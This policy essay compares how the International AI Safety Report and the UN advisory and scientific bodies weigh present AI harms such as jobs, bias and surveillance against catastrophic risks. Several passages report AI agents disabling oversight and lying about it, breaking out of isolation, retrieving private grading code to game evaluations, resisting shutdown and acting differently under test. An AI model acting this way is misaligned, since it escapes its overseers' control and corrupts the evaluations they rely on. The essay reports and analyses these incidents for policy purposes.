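In 2025 most of the available studies were small. With AI, customer service agents became 14% more productive and software developers did one test task 55.8% faster. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. Among firms that said they used AI, 27% had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported a change in staff numbers, and more than half of those changes were increases.

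The chapter also covers studies of people who lost a job for any reason. Their pay could still be 5% to 30% lower up to 20 years later, even after they had found other work, and their risk of dying rose by 50% to 100% in the first year. Job losses are therefore worth taking seriously even if they never amount to a catastrophe for the whole economy.

One passage deals with the complaint that unions had made before Bletchley Park. Employers already used narrow AI to assign tasks, monitor productivity and rate workers in places such as warehouses and call centres. According to the report, studies showed that this often harmed workers' wellbeing, and many employers had adopted the systems without enough testing. The report said that general-purpose AI would probably allow closer monitoring.

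#### The 2026 edition

A year later, the International AI Safety Report had better data on employment. Bengio and colleagues cite two national studies, one Danish and one American, that found no link between AI and overall employment. But other American research found that since late 2022, employment had fallen among younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while holding steady or growing among older workers in the same occupations. In Britain, firms with high exposure had slowed hiring, especially for junior posts.

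The two sets of findings are compatible, because a fall among junior staff in some occupations may be too small to show up in national figures. Employers may also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. The edition's account of how automation changes a job also fits this. If software takes over the simpler tasks, which trainees usually do, the job requires more skill, so pay tends to rise but fewer people can get it. If it takes over the expert tasks instead, more people can do the job but it tends to pay less.

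The evidence on young workers is still fairly weak. Most studies use exposure, a measure of whether AI could do a job's tasks, because there is little data on which employers use AI. Rising interest rates were also slowing hiring in late 2022 at technology firms, which employ many of the people in exposed occupations.

#### Evidence from later in 2026

Later figures show a similar pattern. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026, which does not suggest mass job losses, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). The clearest decline is in particular kinds of work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) found that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left went into other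 customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

AI is a likely cause of the decline, because call centres were an obvious place for it to replace people and the decline coincided with the spread of chatbots. The timing alone doesn't prove it, though. Neither source gives figures by age, so they don't show whether young workers are still doing worse.

### Where events overtook the 2026 edition

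The International AI Safety Report expressed more concern about loss of control from one text to the next, but never described existing systems as capable of causing it. The 2024 text described broad agreement that the risk from existing systems was not significant. The 2025 text noted "modest" progress in abilities that could help an AI system escape control, such as planning and deception. By 2026, models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and made false statements about it afterwards.

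Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment where it could do damage, for example with internet access or permission to run code. They thought the first condition was still some way off, because models showed only rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities, mostly in laboratories, and usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also thought that long periods of independent work by models were "not yet feasible".

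These statements are based on evidence from before December 2025, and some were out of date by the following autumn. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

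That same month, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code, according to a statement by the company in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The 2026 edition's examples of models interfering with oversight came from simulations, whereas this incident took place on real computers.

Anthropic reported four similar break-ins between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The models ignored signs that they were attacking real systems. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

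The view that agents can't work independently for long is also out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher.

None of the break-ins meets the edition's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The companies were able to investigate and carry on working. The incidents fit the edition's three conditions quite well. Anthropic's models could do damage partly because someone had mistakenly given them internet access, and the edition singles out access as a relevant feature of a deployment. The framework is therefore still useful, but the edition's reassurance about current systems needs revising.

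### Why the writers dropped bias

#### The reasons they gave

According to a footnote in the 2026 edition, its focus on "emerging risks" is narrower than that of the previous edition, which also covered "bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The 2026 edition also dropped the chapters on market concentration and the gap between countries in AI development, though the footnote does not mention these topics. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", but did not say whom he had consulted.

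One reason was uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues argue that the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest", and that a careful review of the evidence is therefore most valuable there. The 2025 edition had described two ways to ease the dilemma. A government or company can decide in advance which test results will trigger extra safeguards, or a government can require developers to show that a model is safe before release. Both are easier to apply to a dangerous ability that a laboratory can test for than to gradual harm across thousands of workplaces.

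The other reason was to complement work elsewhere, including that of the UN scientific panel. The report also cited the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments treated frontier risks separately from wider concerns such as fairness.

There is a good case for dropping bias from the report. The break-ins of 2026 show how quickly the evidence on frontier risks can go out of date, and a team that covers fewer subjects can follow each one more closely. More evidence may also be less useful on bias than on loss of control. If the civil society communiqué at Bletchley Park was right that existing research justified compulsory testing, governments needed to pass and enforce laws on bias more than they needed another summary of the evidence.

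#### Why the reasons are not enough

The obvious objection is that frontier models are biased too. Studies of language models found the newer forms of bias described in the 2025 edition, such as different answers for different dialects. A biased model can also do more harm as it becomes more capable, because employers, banks and hospitals will trust it with more decisions. One defence of the change is that older, weaker models can be biased but are little help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. But older models can also write scam emails and produce deepfakes, and the 2026 edition still has a chapter on those.

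Uncertainty does not set bias apart from the other risks either. Researchers have firmly established that AI systems can be biased, but they know much less about how to measure bias, when a developer has reduced it enough, or how models treat people in groups that few researchers have studied. Deepfakes and scams are also well documented, and the 2026 report kept them while acknowledging that nobody has good figures on how common they are.

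Some of the research on bias remains in other chapters. The 2026 edition mentions biased medical information in its chapter on unreliable systems and warns that errors could lead to someone being wrongly denied care. But these examples are brief, and a reader could easily finish the report without learning that AI systems discriminate.

The division of labour with the UN was also premature. The UN scientific panel began work only in the month the second edition came out, so it had not yet published anything to replace the missing chapters. The second edition could have kept a short chapter on bias for one more year, or pointed readers to the 2025 chapter as the most recent review.

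Politics may have played a part, but there is no direct evidence of it. Staff at the British AI Security Institute help run the report's secretariat, and DSIT, the British technology department, planned to keep running it until a permanent international home could be agreed. The institute had dropped its own work on bias in February 2025, just as planning for the second edition began. The American government had also turned against much of the language of inclusion. However, under the first report's rules, Bengio decided its scope, and nobody has shown that either government asked him to drop bias. He may have hoped that a narrower report would keep the United States on the panel, but the country did not stay.

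#### Why jobs stayed

The International AI Safety Report does not explain why the chapter on jobs stayed, but the topic fits the report's definition better than bias does. The number of jobs that AI replaces will depend heavily on what the most capable models can do in a few years. Economists disagree about that number, partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people can. Jobs also concern every government, including those that see discrimination as a problem for domestic law.

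If the report had applied its focus on frontier AI consistently, it would probably have kept the chapter on the environment as well. AI's electricity use depends on how many large models companies train and run, and the 2025 report found no clear sign that the growth was slowing.

The chapter on jobs also became narrower. The 2026 version covers employment, wages, productivity and inequality, but omits the earlier passage on software that monitors and manages workers, which was about harm already happening in warehouses and call centres. The chapter is now mostly about jobs that people may lose or never get, the part of the subject that already interested safety researchers. A union official could use the new figures on young workers to argue for more training places, but would need the 2025 edition for evidence against an employer's scheduling software.

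## Whose risks did the UN report Governing AI for Humanity put first?

The UN advisory body put the risks to vulnerable people and poorer countries first. Most of the dangers it describes in *Governing AI for Humanity* are present harms or a lack of access to AI. Loss of control and human extinction come up mainly near the end, in a discussion of whether the world might one day need an international AI agency. Yet the body thought these dangers were the most likely to justify an agency with enforcement powers.

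### The advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres picked the UN AI Advisory Body's 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the body's *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The members first met in October 2023, published an interim report that December and released the final report on 19 September 2024.

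The body included supporters of both agendas. Abeba Birhane and Alondra Nelson, who have mostly worked on present harms, served alongside Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute. Two members, Marietje Schaake and Yi Zeng, had chaired roundtables at Bletchley Park. Google's James Manyika was one of the two chairs, and OpenAI and Microsoft each had an executive on the body. The body does well on the second test, which concerns seats and time, except that no member came from a trade union.

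The final United Nations report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. The members call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous. They did not record who objected to what, so readers can't tell whether anyone wanted more about extinction or a stronger agency. The International AI Safety Report is more open about disagreement, since its 2024 draft printed the Irish nominee's objections.

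The body held expert discussions on subjects such as children, gender, farming, the future of work and the rule of law, and three sessions on peace and security. None of the discussions or sessions was about loss of control, so the consultation leaned towards present harms before anyone drafted the final text.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

In its interim report, the United Nations body looked at risk in three ways. It considered the technical limits of AI, such as bias and invented facts, then how people misuse AI or rely on it too much, and finally who or what is vulnerable. It preferred to start from vulnerability because AI changes so fast that a complete list of its risks would be a "fool's errand".

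The final report sorts risks under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Groups such as migrants and disabled people come under politics and society. The UN advisory body wanted governments to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable, as well as what the risk is.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software wrongly marked foreigners as likely fraudsters. Someone who sorts risks by technical cause would classify this as bias and naturally try to fix the data or the model.

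Under the UN scheme, the same case counts as a threat to one person's right to equal treatment, as unfair treatment of a group, and as damage to trust in public institutions. The people at risk are claimants without citizenship, the setting is the welfare system, and the office is responsible for the decision even if it bought the software from someone else. This suggests human checks, a right of appeal and compensation, all of which would help even if nobody could repair the model. The scheme applies equally to software that is far from frontier AI, as this is.

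The UN scheme works less well for a biological weapon made with AI's help. Classified by cause, this is malicious use, one of the safety report's three classes, and the obvious response is to test models and block dangerous answers. The UN scheme lists biological dangers as one example under individuals' health and safety, alongside loneliness and driverless cars. Asking who is vulnerable helps identify places with weak hospitals, which need help to prepare. But nearly everyone is exposed, and most people can do little to protect themselves. The best places to stop the weapon are the AI developer and the DNA supplier, and a government that starts by considering the victims may get to them last.

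The scheme also has no measure of scale or likelihood. It includes both "fake friends" and lethal autonomous weapons, but a minister couldn't use it to decide which to deal with first.

Sorting risks by who they affect is most useful for building a policy around one group, as the UN advisory body does for children. Experts discussed measures for children that include compulsory assessments of how an AI system affects them, strict data protection and design that isn't addictive. A list sorted by technical cause would spread these measures across several chapters.

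The interim report has a short passage on "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", which mentions a possible threat to humanity's existence and the debate over how to assess it. The final report's chapter on risks leaves this out. The word "extinction" appears later, in an account of fears people expressed during the consultations. The advisory body says it concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science".

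### What 348 experts feared

Some of the evidence for this emphasis came from a survey that the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran for the body from 13 to 25 May 2024. It had 348 respondents from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. The respondents included 191 men and 155 women, and 127 had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

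Survey respondents rated how concerned they were that harm from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. They rated 14 areas from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The table shows the six areas that concerned them most, plus loss of control.

| Area | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
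| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of control | Under 50% | 2.95 | 3.28 |

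The same four areas ranked highest in both halves of the sample, and loss of control ranked last or second to last. But respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about loss of control than Western respondents were, and the gap was larger than the one on discrimination. This is some evidence against the view that loss of control is mainly a concern of rich countries.

African respondents were the most concerned overall and those from Asia and the Pacific the least. Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas, especially about human rights violations, which they rated 4.12 on average against the men's 3.49. People who had trained or developed AI were slightly less worried than others about most areas. The 188 people who gave a usable answer about who might suffer most named the global South (46 mentions) and marginalised communities (43) most often.

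The sample doesn't represent the public, or even AI experts in general. The envoy's office invited people from its own networks and the body's, including participants in the expert discussions, then added people whom early respondents suggested. People who take part in UN consultations may well care more than other experts about the UN's usual subjects. The regional samples are also small, with 30 people from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe.

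The question put catastrophic risks at a disadvantage because it asked about only the next 18 months. A researcher who expected loss of control within ten years could honestly have answered "not concerned". The survey also had no separate item on biological weapons, which would presumably fall under malicious use by non-state actors. Its examples of such use were crime and terrorism, so the 72% could include people thinking of online fraud.

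The 18 months ended in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The respondents' ranking is a poor guide to what governments should prepare for, though it may have been right for those 18 months.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The body's main argument for a UN role was that most countries had no part in earlier talks. It examined seven international initiatives from outside the UN:

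- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- a ministers' declaration from the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministers' statement from Seoul (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. These include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. Some of the 118 have substantial AI industries or research. Nine are among the top 60 AI nations, according to United Nations slides on the report.

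The figure of seven is less striking than it looks, because one of the initiatives is a statement by the G7, which has only seven member countries. No more than seven countries could have taken part in all the initiatives. The figure of 118 is better evidence, though the body left out regional initiatives and the UN's own agreements, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

The body says this exclusion affects which subjects governments discuss. It names five that matter in some regions but seldom reach the agenda: training data, access to computing power, help with building AI skills and institutions, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict.

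The argument is convincing for access, which the Bletchley Park summit barely covered. As more countries took part, access became the first priority in Paris and the main subject in New Delhi. The argument is weaker for discrimination. Britain wanted a narrow topic for Bletchley Park and left most of that subject to other bodies, but the declaration that 87 countries endorsed in New Delhi doesn't contain the word "discrimination" either.

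The survey doesn't suggest that inviting more countries would have removed loss of control from the agenda either. They would probably have added access as a third subject without settling the dispute over present harms and catastrophic risks.

### The seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What it would do | Which agenda it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, and separately on new dangers | Both |
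| 2. Policy dialogue | Let governments and others share good practice and serious incidents twice a year | Both |
| 3. Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for testing AI, and look for gaps | Both, depending on the standards |
| 4. Capacity development network | Train officials and researchers, and share computing power | Mainly access |
| 5. Global fund | Pay for computing power, data and testing tools where countries can't afford them | Mainly access |
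| 6. Data framework | Set common principles for the origin, privacy and use of training data | Present harms and access |
| 7. AI office | Support the other six from inside the UN Secretariat | Both |

The standards exchange could help both agendas. The body points out that "fairness" and "safety" have no agreed definitions, so two companies can both call their models fair or safe and mean different things. The AI office would also have helped with catastrophic risks. Risk thresholds and safety frameworks were among the first subjects it could bring to the policy dialogue, and governments left both out of the Paris Statement five months later.

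None of the report's seven recommendations would give a wrongly accused benefit claimant anywhere to complain. But many people the body consulted had asked for ways to hold someone accountable for discriminatory AI and to put the damage right, and some had wanted a new organisation with "muscle and teeth".

The UN did not have the money for the fund, which the body estimated would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. The body noted that this was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. But there was a poor precedent for relying on voluntary gifts, since companies had given the UN's existing Joint SDG Fund, which pays for development work, a total of $83,155 since 2017.

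Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out. They accepted the first two recommendations in principle, which led to the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. For the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". They also requested a proposal for an office, but one that would coordinate the UN's digital work in general.

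### Why the body did not propose an agency

Guterres said in 2023 that he would look favourably on a new UN agency for AI. The Independent reported that he suggested modelling it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The advisory body was invited in its instructions to work out the functions, form and timetable of such an agency, but it decided not to recommend one yet.

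The report's two main reasons were that nobody had made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some of those consulted had also pointed out that states would first need to agree on treaty obligations for such an agency to enforce.

The body also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, difficult to hide, and need specific materials that governments largely control. The body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor difficult to hide. This is a fair objection to copying the IAEA, but it applies less to frontier models, because only a few companies can train them and they need huge amounts of computing power. Inspectors would at least know where to start looking.

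Three developments might change the body's mind:

- Someone may be about to develop AI systems that nobody could control or contain.
- Someone may deploy systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state.
- AI systems may show signs of "superintelligence", or ability far beyond that of people.

The first and third are catastrophic risks, and the second could matter to both agendas. The list does not include widespread discrimination, even if it is well documented. The agency could investigate grave breaches of human rights and coordinate remedies, but people harmed by AI might have to wait for a more dramatic danger before governments created it.

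The advisory body did not explain how to measure these thresholds, and it left the decision to UN member states. It also conceded that AI develops so fast that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. It therefore proposed that the scientific panel watch for threats and that governments be able to share incidents in the policy dialogue. This works only if companies disclose what has gone wrong and governments pass it on. In September 2026, 21 countries asked UN members to consider a new body similar to the agency that the advisory body had put off.

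### Criticism from both sides

In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024), a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, assessed the report's interim version from a human rights standpoint. He praised the advisory body for naming current harms when much of the debate was about "civilization-ending tools". But he found it "glaring" that the interim report never mentioned the UN's human rights office. He also thought it paid too little attention to AI's environmental costs, and was puzzled that a group so worried about concentrated power had not considered competition law.

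The body addressed some of this in the final version. It gave the environment its own heading among the risks and called for human rights to be at the centre of AI governance. It also mentioned the human rights office several times, but mostly as one of many agencies that could advise or lend staff, whereas Kaye had wanted the office to have a central role. The body listed competition law as a possible workshop topic and otherwise left it to national and regional authorities.

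Timcke (2024), of the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, was harder on the final report in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”*. He thought that the body had given concentrated power less prominence than in its first draft, and that serious redistribution was still a long way off. Timcke is right that the recommendations would leave ownership much as it is. The body did propose a fund, but it said the fund would not guarantee access to advanced computing, so countries that can't afford their own would still depend on whoever owns it.

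He also called it a "significant error" to set weapons aside. That is only partly fair, because the body did write that machines should not make decisions to kill. It also urged states to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and 120 states supported such a treaty. However, none of the seven recommendations deals with military AI, and the AI office would focus on civilian uses. In Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*, the lawyer Jimena Viveros, a member of the body, called weapons the biggest threat and said they posed "existential risks to humanity" and threatened human dignity. The two agendas may be closest on autonomous weapons, but the body could only appeal to states.

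People who fear catastrophe complain instead that voluntary cooperation is too weak for the danger. dw2blog, a blog about future technology, quotes a later report that urges the General Assembly to act on artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at almost any mental task. The report warns that without binding international norms, countries and companies will put speed before security. Its argument also applies to *Governing AI for Humanity*, though it was not reviewing that report. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy and a member of the body, had defended the decision on the agency at the launch, telling reporters that none was needed for now but that the body was "not saying that we would never need something like that".

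The body was probably right about what governments would accept in 2024. Even its light proposals were too much for some of them, since the Compact replaced the proposed fund with a request for ideas. But the critics who asked for "muscle and teeth" and those who want binding limits on the most capable systems both need, for different reasons, an institution that can compel a company or a government to act, which none of the seven recommendations would create.

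## What have the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue done with both agendas?

The UN scientific panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026, covers both agendas unevenly. It has a good deal on disinformation, harm to children and loss of control, a few sentences on discrimination, and nothing on software that schedules or monitors workers. At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week, governments agreed most easily on a third subject, access to AI. Neither body can make rules, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

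### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation that took up the UN advisory body's proposals for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

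Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on how it was run and to have more say in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a resolution that Oweke calls vague and that does not explain how the panel should decide its own procedures.

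The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes what each body may do.

| | UN scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| May | Write a yearly report and shorter briefs, form working groups, consult outside experts, update the General Assembly up to twice a year | Discuss cooperation, share good practice, compare national rules, hear from companies and civil society |
| May not | Set rules, prescribe policy or cover military AI | Regulate, enforce or cover military AI |

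The panel cannot cover military subjects, which rules out autonomous weapons. It also interpreted this ban as excluding the malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies, so it can consider a terrorist's biological weapon but not an army's. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres still called for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech in Geneva.

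### Forty members and two chairs

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in an open call in autumn 2025. Guterres proposed 40 of them, taking account of expertise, discipline, region and sex, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Two countries voted against the appointments, although the resolution creating the panel had passed by consensus. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two members of any nationality. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, four members have their main job at a large American technology company.

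The panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as their chairs on 3 March. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Ressa, a Nobel laureate known for her work on disinformation, co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler.

Their statements in the United Nations (2026) press release differ in emphasis. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

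The two chairs' concerns overlap more than their careers suggest. Ressa's three main points at the launch were that the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating and "control is not guaranteed", according to the United Nations transcript. Bengio also talked about concentrated power, and about children who become emotionally attached to chatbots. However, neither chair is known mainly for work on hiring, welfare or working conditions. They represent concern about disinformation and loss of control better than they represent the complaints in the open letter before the Bletchley Park summit.

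### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is a first attempt that covers seven domains and is mostly about general-purpose AI. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Ressa said the members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, with figures that run through May, while the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that it took three months.

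| Domain | Main finding | Main bearing |
|---|---|---|
| AI science | Capabilities are growing quickly, while tests and oversight lag behind | Catastrophic risks |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Systems built for one task bring real benefits where local staff and services can use them | Access |
| Economy | AI could raise output, but who will gain is unresolved | Job loss, a shared concern |
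| Security, systems and environment | AI helps attackers and is itself open to attack; its environmental costs are rising | Mostly catastrophic risks |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Persuasion, surveillance and concentrated power threaten rights | Mostly present harms |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves few languages well and has harmed vulnerable users | Present harms |
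| Governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but people rarely measure their effects | Both |

The best example in the second domain is a programme in India that used AI to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It saved thousands of patients' sight because an existing care network could treat them. The panel takes this as evidence that access to AI is not enough by itself, which is a useful correction to much of what governments said in New Delhi.

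#### Discrimination

The panel says that biased AI can lead to discrimination, that this is illegal in most jurisdictions, and that it often affects women, children and racial minorities. It cites studies of hiring tools and of methods for detecting discrimination but does not give their results, so a minister would learn very little about how common the problem is or what reduces it.

The evidence on language is much better. Tigrinya has between seven and nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and, in text for patients, intravenous antibiotics to insecticides. These are plainly present harms, and they affect people whom AI developers have mostly ignored.

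The panel also reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, and that 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls. The 99% figure probably applies only to sexual deepfakes, because elsewhere the panel makes the same point only about pornography.

The panel's report presents systems built for one task mainly as success stories. The panel considers them easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose AI, and its examples come largely from medicine, where regulators already approve new tools. The report has no passage on welfare software like the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which was also built for one task but was poorly governed.

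#### Labour

Like the safety report, the panel cites research from the United States and Denmark. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

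That may be true, but this comparison is weak support for it, because the American figure is for young people in exposed jobs, whereas the panel describes the Danish results as effects on the whole economy.

The panel mostly reports how far economists disagree about the future. Some expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. Most of the evidence comes from rich countries and formal jobs, so it may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. The panel lists labour among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

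The main text and the summary give one statistic differently, which shows how fast the members worked. According to the main text, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives the starting year as 1945 and does not mention the United States.

#### Information and persuasion

Some of the most detailed evidence concerns Ressa's subject. In experiments, further training made language models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the wording of their instructions could add another 27%. Between 15% and 40% of the claims made by models tuned to persuade were probably misinformation, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones.

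The effect on elections is harder to judge. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, and in one case callers used a cloned voice of a head of state to discourage people from voting. The panel states that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections, but in a later box it accepts that experts dispute the role of AI in such cases. The later, more cautious statement is better supported, because a count of deepfakes does not show how many people changed their vote.

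The panel also covers chatbots that flatter users and confirm whatever they already believe. It cites court cases in which families allege that chatbots already in wide use contributed to suicides, including that of a 14-year-old boy.

The panel comes close to giving advice on this subject. It says the "most urgent governance shift" is from removing individual posts to regulating the systems that target and persuade people. Ressa called this the report's strongest directional claim. The claim is about a harm already under way, which counts against the idea that Bengio's concerns dominated the panel.

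#### Loss of control

The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes good results less reassuring. The panel expects the risk of losing control to grow as people give agents more freedom to act, and considers current oversight inadequate.

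The panel doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is, and the lack of a guarantee shouldn't be read as an estimate. Its evidence on resistance to shutdown came from laboratories. The figures end before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems, so the next report should have more evidence.

The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, after it began using advanced models to look for them, it fixed 423. Attackers could use such models to find bugs too. The panel is more tentative about biological weapons. It thinks AI is lowering the expertise they require, but describes the extent of the risk as poorly understood.

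### Did the panel cover what the safety report left out?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN panel. The panel covered all four subjects that the report listed as left out, though some in much more depth than others.

| Subject | What the panel covers | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Discrimination as a breach of rights and as a technical failure; unequal results across languages | Brief on discrimination, detailed on language |
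| Privacy | Surveillance, mass data collection, intimate data from AI companions | Several short passages |
| Environment | Energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste | Short, with no figures for AI's total use |
| Copyright | Legal clarity on training data, and whether existing law can adapt | Two passing mentions |

The panel gave more attention to market concentration and the gap between countries, which the safety report had also dropped. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, and companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The safety report's 2025 chapter is still a better source on bias and discrimination than the two newest reports together.

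The panel does join the two agendas in one passage, which lists bias, deception, flattery and loss of control together as "alignment" risks, meaning cases where AI behaves differently from what people want. This grouping makes sense for engineers, who may need similar tests for bias and deception. But it covers only part of the problem of discrimination, because an office can use an accurate model to carry out an unfair policy.

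Bengio leads both reports, and the panel repeatedly cites the safety report, including for the evidence dilemma, so the two are not independent. Tanner and colleagues write that people at a policy discussion in July saw international forums converging on AI risks, partly because of these two reports. Some of that convergence comes from Bengio's work reaching governments through both.

### The panel's critics

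#### Developers' evidence and hidden disagreement

The sharpest early criticism appeared in Tech Policy Press on 8 July. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the panel warns about companies testing their own products, then relies heavily on evidence from those companies and from groups close to them. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was not opposed to the idea of one.

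The complaint is fair about the passage on Anthropic's Mythos model, which draws partly on the company's own publications. It is weaker for other figures, because METR, an outside evaluator, measured how quickly the length of software tasks that AI can do is growing, and the Firefox numbers came from Mozilla. But the panel should have explained how it weighed a company's evidence against anyone else's.

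Tucker and colleagues also think the panel concealed disagreement that its mandate requires it to document. The members affirm a "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, a phrase the advisory body had also used. The panel reports that economists disagree about growth, but not whether any of its own members disagreed about loss of control.

At the launch a week earlier, Ressa had said that with 40 scientists "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She presented this as a strength, and it does make the report harder to dismiss as alarmist. But the same process could have excluded a well-supported minority view, whether about extinction or discrimination.

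The critics also complained that the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risks first and gave the harms of existing systems "much thinner treatment". This is right about discrimination and work but unfair to the report as a whole, which has two domains mostly about present harms and covers deepfakes, chatbots and surveillance at length. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point when they ask how the members chose and ranked their topics, because the report does not explain that.

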